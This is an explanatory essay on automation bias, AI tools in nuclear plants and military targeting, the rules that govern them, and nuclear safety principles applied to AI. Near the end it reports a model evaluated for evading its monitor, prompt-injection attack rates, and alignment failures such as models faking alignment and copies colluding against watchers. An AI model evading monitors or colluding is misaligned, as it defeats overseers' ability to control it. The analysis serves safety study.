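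People can also misread a machine's correct data. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards the ship. One also reported a military identification signal when the airliner was sending a civilian one. The crew had only a few minutes to act, were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and expected an air attack. The Navy's investigators concluded that, under stress, they had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The crew probably would not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted the system's data more.

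Both kinds of mistake occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg fired on US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. A data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed and that the link and the identification equipment were working properly.

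The USS Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed a friendly jet, whose crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed another jet. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning outside the cruiser came from a legal officer on another ship in the strike group, who noticed that a supposed enemy missile carried a friendly marking. The warning arrived too late to help. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

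### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) is a detailed summary of CNN's account, which relied on four people familiar with the episode.

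An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, so nothing looked obviously wrong to readers. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war".

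The evidence that the chatbot made the error is fairly direct, but all of it comes from CNN's four anonymous sources. Later articles repeat their account without confirming it. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim that a war nearly followed is one source's opinion.

Keating says the episode appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is a reasonable inference, but he also notes that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst might have trusted it over contrary evidence, or might have had none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden the weakness of their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to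 see where the data came from.

People stopped this mistake. According to Schuler, officials rechecked the underlying intelligence, which gave them information independent of the report, and they had the authority to cancel. They also had time, since a cargo ship is slow. If an equally polished report had described an incoming missile, they would have had only minutes for the same check.

### The school in Minab

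On February 28, 2026, the first day of the same war, US missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible and traced the mistake to old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. A fence had separated it from the base since at least 2016, and satellite pictures showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019.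 The analyst's software was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

The part played by AI is much less certain. The military used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the company Palantir that can suggest targets and also draws on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The accounts differ:

- Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.
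- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts behind a target list built over decades.
- Bloomberg's sources later said that Maven had included the site among its recommendations and that some staff had placed too much confidence in them, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
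- The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

These accounts are compatible, since people could have left the wrong label in the database and Maven could then have passed it on as a recommendation. Nobody has shown publicly that AI caused the strike, or that staff would have caught the error without Maven. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its findings late that month.

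The checks around the decision had also weakened. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources. ProPublica reports that Central Command's team for such work had shrunk from ten people to one before the military refilled a few of the posts. Meanwhile, Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

Speed of this kind moves the burden to the reviewers. If a proper check of one target takes two hours, a list of 1,000 needs

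1,000 × 2 / 8 = 250

eight-hour shifts, however quickly the software produced it. Reviewers with less time than that must skip checks or do them badly. Albergotti makes the fair point that AI could help here too, because comparing old and new satellite images, or simply searching the internet, might have revealed the school. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This would help only if the second review used newer or different data.

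If a human approved the strike at Minab, as Petraeus believes, a rule that a human must approve each strike would not have prevented it.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island as his main example to argue that serious accidents are built into systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways operators can neither foresee nor easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, the failed pumps, the stuck valve and the misleading light were all minor faults on their own. Perrow warned that another safety device can make matters worse because it is one more part that interacts with the rest, and he concluded that society should give up both nuclear power and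 nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied organizations that seemed safer than this theory would predict. These included air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets a few metres apart with few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organizations. They had spare people and equipment, constant training, a habit of reporting mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. On a carrier, even junior sailors can halt flight operations if they see a danger.

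The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. One of his cases comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. The alarms were meant to protect the weapons, but someone had wired the one at Volk Field in Wisconsin wrongly, so it sent the crews of nuclear-armed fighters running to their aircraft. An officer stopped them from taking off by driving onto the runway.

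A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon. Seventeen years later, in 1979, training data caused a much larger false alarm. Sagan argued that organizations learn poorly from such events, partly because secrecy and the fear of blame discourage people from reporting them.

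Defenders of the high-reliability school can point out that every one of these mistakes ended without a nuclear explosion. The record is less reassuring than it sounds. If three serious false warnings, all caught in time, are the only evidence, the formula for testing gives

(1 − p)³ = 0.05

and p is about 0.63. Three successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of failure above 63% per warning. Perrow's theory has its own weakness, because it does not say how often accidents should happen. Decades without one do not refute it, and each new accident appears to confirm it.

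American nuclear plants provide evidence for both sides. After 1979 the industry set up its own inspectorate, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. That drop is strong evidence that organizations can learn. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The company had put off cleaning and inspections that could have revealed the damage much earlier.

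The two schools may be describing different kinds of work. An aircraft carrier's crew lands jets thousands of times a year, sees each mistake immediately and can correct it. High reliability seems to depend on that practice, and nobody gets comparable practice at handling a nuclear attack.

### Reactor operators and weapon crews

| | Reactor operators | Warning officers | Launch crews |
|---|---|---|---|
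| Information | Many instruments, some independent | Satellites and radars, when both can see the threat | The order and its codes |
| Time | Often hours | Minutes | Minutes |
| Authority | Can shut down the reactor | Can report that an alarm is false | Must carry out an authentic, lawful order |
| Practice | Simulators and daily operation | Drills and frequent minor alarms | Drills |

Reactor operators come closest to meeting all four conditions, largely because of changes after Three Mile Island. Plants installed instruments that show whether relief valves are actually open. New procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so operators can protect the core before they know what has broken. Operators now typically spend about one week in six in training, much of it on a simulator of their own control room, and the NRC licenses each of them.

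Launch crews train for a nuclear launch they have never carried out, so their superiors can judge them only by test scores. In 2014 the Air Force found that about half the launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Commanders had treated anything less than a perfect score as a threat to an officer's career. High scores were therefore a poor measure of how the crews would perform.

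Designers of newer reactors have also reduced the need for quick human action. Some countries expect a plant to get through the first 30 minutes of an accident without help from its operators, and the AP1000's passive cooling is meant to last three days. Governments could also give leaders more time by planning to retaliate only after an attack had landed, using submarines that would survive it. Leaders would then know a warning was false when nothing exploded. But land-based missiles might be destroyed in their silos, and some military planners have so far been unwilling to give up the option of launching them before an attack lands.

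## Where AI now has a role in plants and weapons, and what the rules say

Most of the AI now used in nuclear plants and military headquarters advises people, so its safety depends on how well they check its advice. A few systems act without approval for each step. For those, the important questions are whether the automation uses AI at all and what could overrule it.

### Document assistants in American plants

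In 2026 the owners of nearly all 94 US power reactors received offers of AI tools, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The most widely available tool is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, from the California startup Atomic Canyon. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry groups helped develop it, including the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the inspectorate the industry set up after Three Mile Island.

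Plants are using AI more modestly than the article suggests when it describes them integrating it into their "operations". NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and finds records of how other plants handled similar problems. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the company trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. A troubleshooting tool was still in development in August. Nuclearn, a rival with more than 65 US partners, sells software that searches plant records and speeds up regulatory paperwork.

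The appeal of such tools is the time they could save. Staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which uses an earlier Atomic Canyon product, spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, the working time of seven or eight people, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025).

These tools are advisers, and IEEE Spectrum notes that they stay well away from the running of the plant. A worker who doubts an answer can open the original document, usually with hours or days to spare. The weak point is that many plants share one assistant. Suppose NIVA misreads a maintenance standard, 50 plants ask about it, and engineers catch the mistake nine times out of ten. Then

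50 × 1/10 = 5

plants would make the same error on the same type of equipment. The chatbot report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship spread in a similar way, once an analyst had turned it into an ordinary-looking document.

The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* includes a report on another advisory tool, ThermalLimits.ai, which Blue Wave developed with the plant owners Constellation and Southern Nuclear. It forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. A wrong forecast could lead engineers to plan too small a margin, but they can check the forecast against the plant's monitoring as the reactor runs.

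People in the industry disagree about how much further AI should go. In 2025 Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said there was "no way in hell" AI should be running a nuclear plant "right now". By October 2026, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), he no longer limited his objection to "right now" and expected people to make the operating decisions for a very long time. Some US officials are more ambitious. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covers a talk by a Department of Energy scientist at an IAEA symposium. According to its headline, the administration's top nuclear scientists think AI can replace humans in power plants.

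### Remote control of a reactor at Purdue

AI has already adjusted the power of a tiny research reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's July 2026 release, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, describes the experiment on PUR1, at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions through a cloud service in Virginia, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand.

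The researchers did this in two stages, and only the second used AI. They began with a digital control loop, a conventional program that measures the power and corrects any deviation. They then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that improves by trial and reward, and ran it in a software simulation of the reactor. They aimed only to hold the power steady and smooth out small fluctuations.

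In both stages, the AI system was a controller with fixed limits. It worked alongside the reactor's own safety controls, which could overrule it at any time. This kept the long-standing separation between control and protection, with AI used only for control.

The experiment says little about large reactors. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* compares PUR1's output to that of ten microwave ovens, or roughly 10 kilowatts. Even if decay heat were 7% of that immediately after shutdown, it would be

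10 kilowatts × 7% = 0.7 kilowatts

which is less than one microwave oven. A large power reactor, which gives off about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, would still produce about 200 megawatts at the same moment. At PUR1, a safety system that stops the chain reaction has done nearly all the work of reaching a safe state. In a power plant it would also have to protect the cooling from a controller's mistakes. The release gives no figures for how long the AI ran or how well it did compared with the conventional loop, so it is hard to tell what the AI added.

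### China's accelerator-driven reactor

The Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES) is a Chinese reactor design whose developers plan to use AI throughout. The reactor is subcritical, meaning it cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. An accelerator fires protons at a target, which releases the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

With invented but plausible figures, suppose each generation of neutrons is 97% as large as the last. One neutron from the target then leads to

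1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.97) ≈ 33

neutrons in total before the chain dies out. If the beam stops, so does the reaction. 叶 and 刁 (2026), in *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电*, describe the accelerator as the master switch of the whole system and add that air cooling without pumps would remove the decay heat even in a total power failure. The test facility, in Guangdong province, should be finished in 2028.

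In July 2026 the developers released a plan for the AI. 第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026) lists four uses: fast simulation to shorten design work, control to keep the beam steady, early warning of faults, and digital assessment of nuclear safety. Simulation, warning and assessment could all be advisory, but controlling the beam would directly affect the reactor, because the beam determines its power.

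The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) says the plan combines data, physical models and expert knowledge to reconcile unpredictable "black-box" AI with strict safety requirements, but does not specify what could overrule the AI. Switching the beam off puts the system in a good safe state, but something still has to switch it off. If the 97% in the example rose to 98%, the total would go from 33 neutrons to 50, and the power would increase by half with no change in the beam. An AI that failed to notice would hold final authority unless an independent circuit could cut the beam in time, in which case the AI would be a controller with fixed limits.

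### What nuclear regulators have said

No regulator seems to have written a separate rulebook for AI in reactor safety systems. The NRC began checking its regulations and more than 500 guides in June 2023, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some areas needing clarification. (The agency's page on the subject, updated in November 2026, now calls AI "super intelligence", including when it means software for sorting event reports.)

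"Sufficient" means that an applicant could submit an AI under the existing rules, including their requirements on shared software mistakes and repeatable outputs, not that the AI would pass. An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) said the regulations were flexible enough but that verifying an AI's explainability was "more nuanced".

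Most of the unresolved points concern evidence. According to NRC slides, a contractor's report identified 71 guides with possible gaps. It recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, testing an AI's computations and predictions, and building fail-safe design into safety systems. An NRC working group was to decide what to do with these recommendations. Rare events are the hardest of these problems because the accidents a protection system is built to handle hardly appear in the operating records an AI would learn from.

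Other gaps exist because the rules assume human operators. Nuclear Engineering International notes that guides on control rooms require clean air, enough oxygen and low radiation so that operators can stay at their posts. In a fully autonomous plant, the same guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment. AI may also need extra tests before a plant starts up.

In September 2024 the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It encourages beneficial uses of AI and sets out issues that developers should address. These are general principles to consider, so each regulator still judges a particular design under its own law.

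The IAEA has also published advice, in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. It belongs to a series that shares good practices and technical information, which is separate from the agency's safety standards.

### AI in intelligence and targeting

Military AI is most advanced in work where a person makes the final decision. The Maven Smart System recommends targets and people approve them, so its role is formally advisory, but human supervision is weak if people have too little time to review each target.

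Some older weapons go further without any modern AI. The Phalanx gun on US warships can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself when its crew has set it to automatic. It relies on programmed rules about such things as speed and direction. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres in

1,500 / 300 = 5 seconds

which is not enough for a sailor to examine the radar data and veto a shot. The crew decides when to turn on the automatic mode and can turn it off again, but while it is on, the gun in practice holds final authority over each shot.

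Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Department of Defense's main rule for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every attack. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

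The directive also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again after significant software changes. They must minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

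Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from sudden attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, do not need these reviews. The exemption is understandable, because the military has used such weapons for decades and a slower defence would be useless, but it applies where people have the least time to intervene. Even systems with a familiar defensive purpose can misidentify their targets, as Patriot batteries did when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

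International rules are less developed. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that encouraged work towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents, and China among the seven that abstained.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, but the decision does not yet restrict any weapon. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also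 resisted binding rules.

### AI in nuclear command and control

Governments have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement matters because two rivals agreed on it, and it rules out giving an AI final authority to launch. But it does not cover the information a leader relies on, so a leader who ordered a strike because an AI had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack would still have kept human control over the decision.

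A year later the UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until governments eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. The dangers listed in the preamble are malfunction, intrusion, misleading outputs, automation bias, and less time to respond.

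The Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these nine have nuclear weapons, so most of the governments whose conduct the resolution was meant to change voted against it. China did not vote against it. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they use the word "demand".

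The United Nations summary of the meeting does not include the opponents' reasons. At least three of them probably did not object to human control itself. The United States had made its promise with China, and the resolution quotes a French and British commitment to human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That wording already covers the information behind a launch order as well as the order itself.

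Other parts of the text are more likely to have drawn objections. It opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of deterrence. It also covers whole communications systems, where a government might want software to reroute messages faster than a person could. And it calls for published policies on systems that governments keep secret. These are inferences from the wording, and the nine governments may not have shared the same objections.

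AI used for intelligence can also affect nuclear decisions, although the rules imply that intelligence and nuclear command are separate. Suppose an AI-written intelligence summary wrongly convinces officials that a rival is preparing to attack. The tool has no connection to the warning system, but officials will find the next false alarm far more believable. In the earlier example, a crisis made an unconfirmed alarm more likely to be real than false. An error in an ordinary intelligence tool could lead officials to believe the same thing even though the chance that the alarm was real had not changed. Resolution 80/23 would not clearly apply to that tool.

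### Evidence about machines or a role for people

Nuclear plant rules mostly require evidence that equipment will work, while rules on the use of weapons mostly require a person to be involved.

| Rule | What it requires of people | What it requires of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rules for reactor protection | Licensed operators, with manual controls for key functions | Must work despite any single failure; designers must address shared software mistakes |
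| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Realistic testing, with no numerical failure limit |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Resolution 80/23 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | No technical standard |

This contrast has exceptions. Section 50.54 of the US federal regulations has long allowed only licensed operators to work the controls of a power reactor and required one to be at the controls while it runs. An AI that moved the control rods in a commercial plant would therefore raise a legal question that better test results could not settle. Weapon designers also have to provide evidence about warheads, under the Walske criteria, but there is no such standard for the systems that inform and transmit the decision to use the weapons.

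Rules that require a human role can prohibit an AI from holding final authority even if no one has worked out how to test it, and they make it clearer who is responsible for an attack. They are also easier for rivals to accept than rules that depend on testing. The NRC can demand a plant owner's test records, but the United States and China are unlikely to show each other their warning software.

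A government can comply with the 2024 statement and resolution 80/23 without making the person an effective barrier, because neither specifies how much time the person must have or requires a source of information that the AI has not processed. An officer with 90 seconds and a single AI-generated display would count as human oversight on a loose reading of either. Plant regulators are stricter, since they accept an operator as the backup for a failed digital system only if the operator would have enough time to act.

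## Which nuclear safety principles work for AI

Rules that require evidence about a machine help only if engineers can produce that evidence. Nuclear engineers' methods for producing it depend on facts about reactors and weapons. For example, a few temperatures and pressures show whether a reactor core is in danger. Comparable facts may not hold for an AI system. The principles that work also differ between an AI that can only adjust a valve and a general-purpose language model, which people can use for almost any task involving text or software.

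### A listed worst case

Reactor designers can cover many milder accidents by designing for a few severe ones, because physical hazards can usually be ranked by size. A wall that stops a 15-metre wave also stops a 10-metre one. This approach is imperfect even for reactors, since a small pipe break can cause problems that a large one does not.

A language model's mistakes do not fall on a single scale, so preventing the worst ones does not necessarily prevent the rest. A model that reliably refuses to help make a weapon may still misread a ship's cargo list. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on long experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They consider design-basis events a systematic way to deal with endless possibilities, but warn that listing enough of these events for AI may be difficult. The developer of a general-purpose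 model usually does not know where people will use it.

When an AI controls equipment, designers can list its possible outputs instead of the possible causes of failure. An AI connected to one cooling valve can close it, open it fully, leave it still when it should move, or move it back and forth until it wears out. If the plant can survive all of these, it doesn't matter why the AI went wrong. Weapon designers did something similar when they stopped listing possible accidents.

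Bloomfield and Rushby also object to planning only for catastrophes, because AI can repeat a minor error on a vast scale. If a model gives a billion answers a day, and one in 10,000 contains a mistake that takes someone an hour to correct, the corrections take 100,000 hours a day, or about 50 years of one person's working time. None of these mistakes would appear on a list of worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend examining representative uses as well, in enough detail to find out whether the safety methods work.

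A list can also be wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its software met the specification. They trace software-related accidents to faulty requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not accounted for the failure of a single sensor. Fukushima's designers made the same kind of mistake when they set the height of the tsunami the plant had to withstand.

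### A safe state

A safe state is useful only if simple equipment can put the system into it. A reactor's control rods fall when the power goes off, and a nuclear weapon stays inert without its arming signals. An AI is just as easy to switch off, but whether that is safe depends on what the AI was doing.

If a plant switches off a document assistant, its workers go back to searching by hand, though any wrong answers they have already copied into procedures stay there. If it switches off an AI that controls cooling, something else has to take over immediately. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest programming AI software to go into "a safe state such as human intervention" when something unusual happens. But human intervention is another layer of protection, not a safe state in itself, and it works only if the person has enough time and information.

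*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa et al., 2025) treats this handover as the main hazard of letting AI share control of a reactor. The AI may ask for help too late, or the operator may take over without understanding the plant's condition. The paper cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, where the switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod was not completed properly and the power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. That plant used ordinary automation, whereas with an AI the operator would also have the difficulty of working out what it had been doing and why.

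It is safer for an independent circuit to shut the reactor down first and keep the cooling running, so that the operator takes over a plant that is already fairly stable. No similar arrangement is available for an AI that reports missile attacks, because ignoring its warning is safe only if the warning is false.

### Simple protection, separate from control

A reactor's protection system can be much simpler than its control system because it only has to detect when the plant is leaving safe conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby call these safe conditions a "viability domain" and recommend simple external guards to keep the system within it. Such a guard does not have to predict what the AI will do. At Purdue, the research reactor's own safety controls could overrule the AI in this way.

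Guards suit tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it. A circuit can compare a temperature with a limit in a fraction of a second. Checking whether an AI's intelligence report is true is beyond any circuit, and it may take an analyst longer than the AI took to write the report.

Developers therefore often use complicated software to monitor other complicated software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released in September, describes a system that monitors the model whenever it uses tools. It also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, so it shows what the model could do, not what it usually does. What the model could do matters more for a protection system.

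In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company or national safety frameworks they examined mentioned guards or diverse backups. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". OpenAI's monitoring partly addresses this complaint because it adds a layer outside the model, but it is far from simple.

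### Independent layers

Reactor engineers can keep layers of protection largely independent by separating the equipment and using different types of it. AI developers also use the term "defence in depth", but many of their layers are ways of training or adjusting the same neural network.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far such layers might fail together. Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. They compared seven techniques:

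- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using principles that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find activity inside the network that corresponds to concepts such as honesty, and alter it.
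- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict events without pursuing goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results.

They then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques marked as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
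| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
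| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to today's models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share nearly all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last condition clearly makes both fail. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model that used debate, so nobody had shown that the pair would work.

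If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when their failures always coincide.

The table cannot show where real AI systems fall between these extremes. Dung and Mai ran no experiments but reasoned from earlier research, and call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They count a technique as vulnerable if it has a non-negligible chance of failing, which could mean 1% or 90%. Some entries are also debatable. The table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to pretence or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

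The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and outside controls. A mechanical stop on a valve works however badly the model's training went, so the safeguards in a complete system could be more independent than the table suggests. Still, the analysis is a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of several training methods together.

Whether safety techniques fail independently also affects which research is worth funding. Suppose one technique fails 1 time in 10. If we add a second that fails 1 time in 20, but only when the first also fails, both fail together 1 time in 20. A less reliable second technique that fails 1 time in 5, independently of the first, would lower that rate to 1 in 50.

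### Many copies of one model

Copies of an AI model come from the same training, so they share mistakes, as the identical programs in a reactor's safety channels do. If one copy fails to recognize a dangerous instruction, a second copy checking its work may well miss it too.

Unlike reactor software, language models usually run with some randomness, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Voting among copies can remove mistakes that come from this randomness, but not mistakes that every copy makes. If one-fifth of a model's errors occur in every copy, voting can reduce the error rate by at most a factor of five, however many copies are used.

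Using a different model as the checker should help. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that diversity increases reliability, but that the increase is very difficult to measure and engineers cannot simply assume independence. Models from different companies, for example, may have learned from much of the same text. Diversity is therefore worth having, but a safety argument can take credit for only part of its benefit.

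Four faulty reactor channels may fail together, but none of them contributes to another's failure, whereas copies of an AI model might collude. If training has given the model a harmful tendency, every copy has it, including those that developers have assigned to watch the others.

### A fixed design

A test result applies only to the system that engineers tested, so a plant owner needs to control later changes.

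Leading AI models change quickly. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and added information on two smaller models, Sol and Luna, on September 22. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers updated versions of both. An addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26, and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 75 days after the first card. OpenAI also revised some of its alignment tests in September, which makes it harder to compare scores over time.

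A plant can meet this condition if its owner keeps using one version of a model. That version will fall behind newer ones, but a controller does not need the latest abilities. The owner would also have to keep the model's instructions, connected tools and searchable documents unchanged, because changing any of them can change the model's behaviour. A plant that rents a model over the internet may not control all of these.

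Being able to copy an AI is an advantage in testing. Supporting a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If a realistic simulation takes an hour, one copy would need 125 days to complete them, while 100 copies running in parallel could finish in 30 hours.

### Calculated failure rates

Engineers can calculate how often a cooling system will fail because they know most of the ways a pump can break, have records of past failures, and can expect next year's pumps to behave much like last year's. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research has none of these advantages. He therefore rejects aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as a standard for AI, but keeps the underlying principle that more severe and irreversible failures require stronger evidence.

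Developers can still measure some failure rates. OpenAI used an automated attacker to test how well its models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect the model. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480.

That is a real improvement, but the figure means something different than it would for a pump, because an attacker can keep varying an attack until it succeeds. If each attack succeeded independently one time in 480, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a human attacker might find a weakness that the automated one missed.

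Independent checking is also rare. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside replication or audit of its central claim. The sample is small, and he classified the papers alone. By his calculation, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Even 28% would be low for a field that has to show that something will not happen, because one overlooked flaw can matter more than all the successful tests.

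#### Guarantees combined with probabilities

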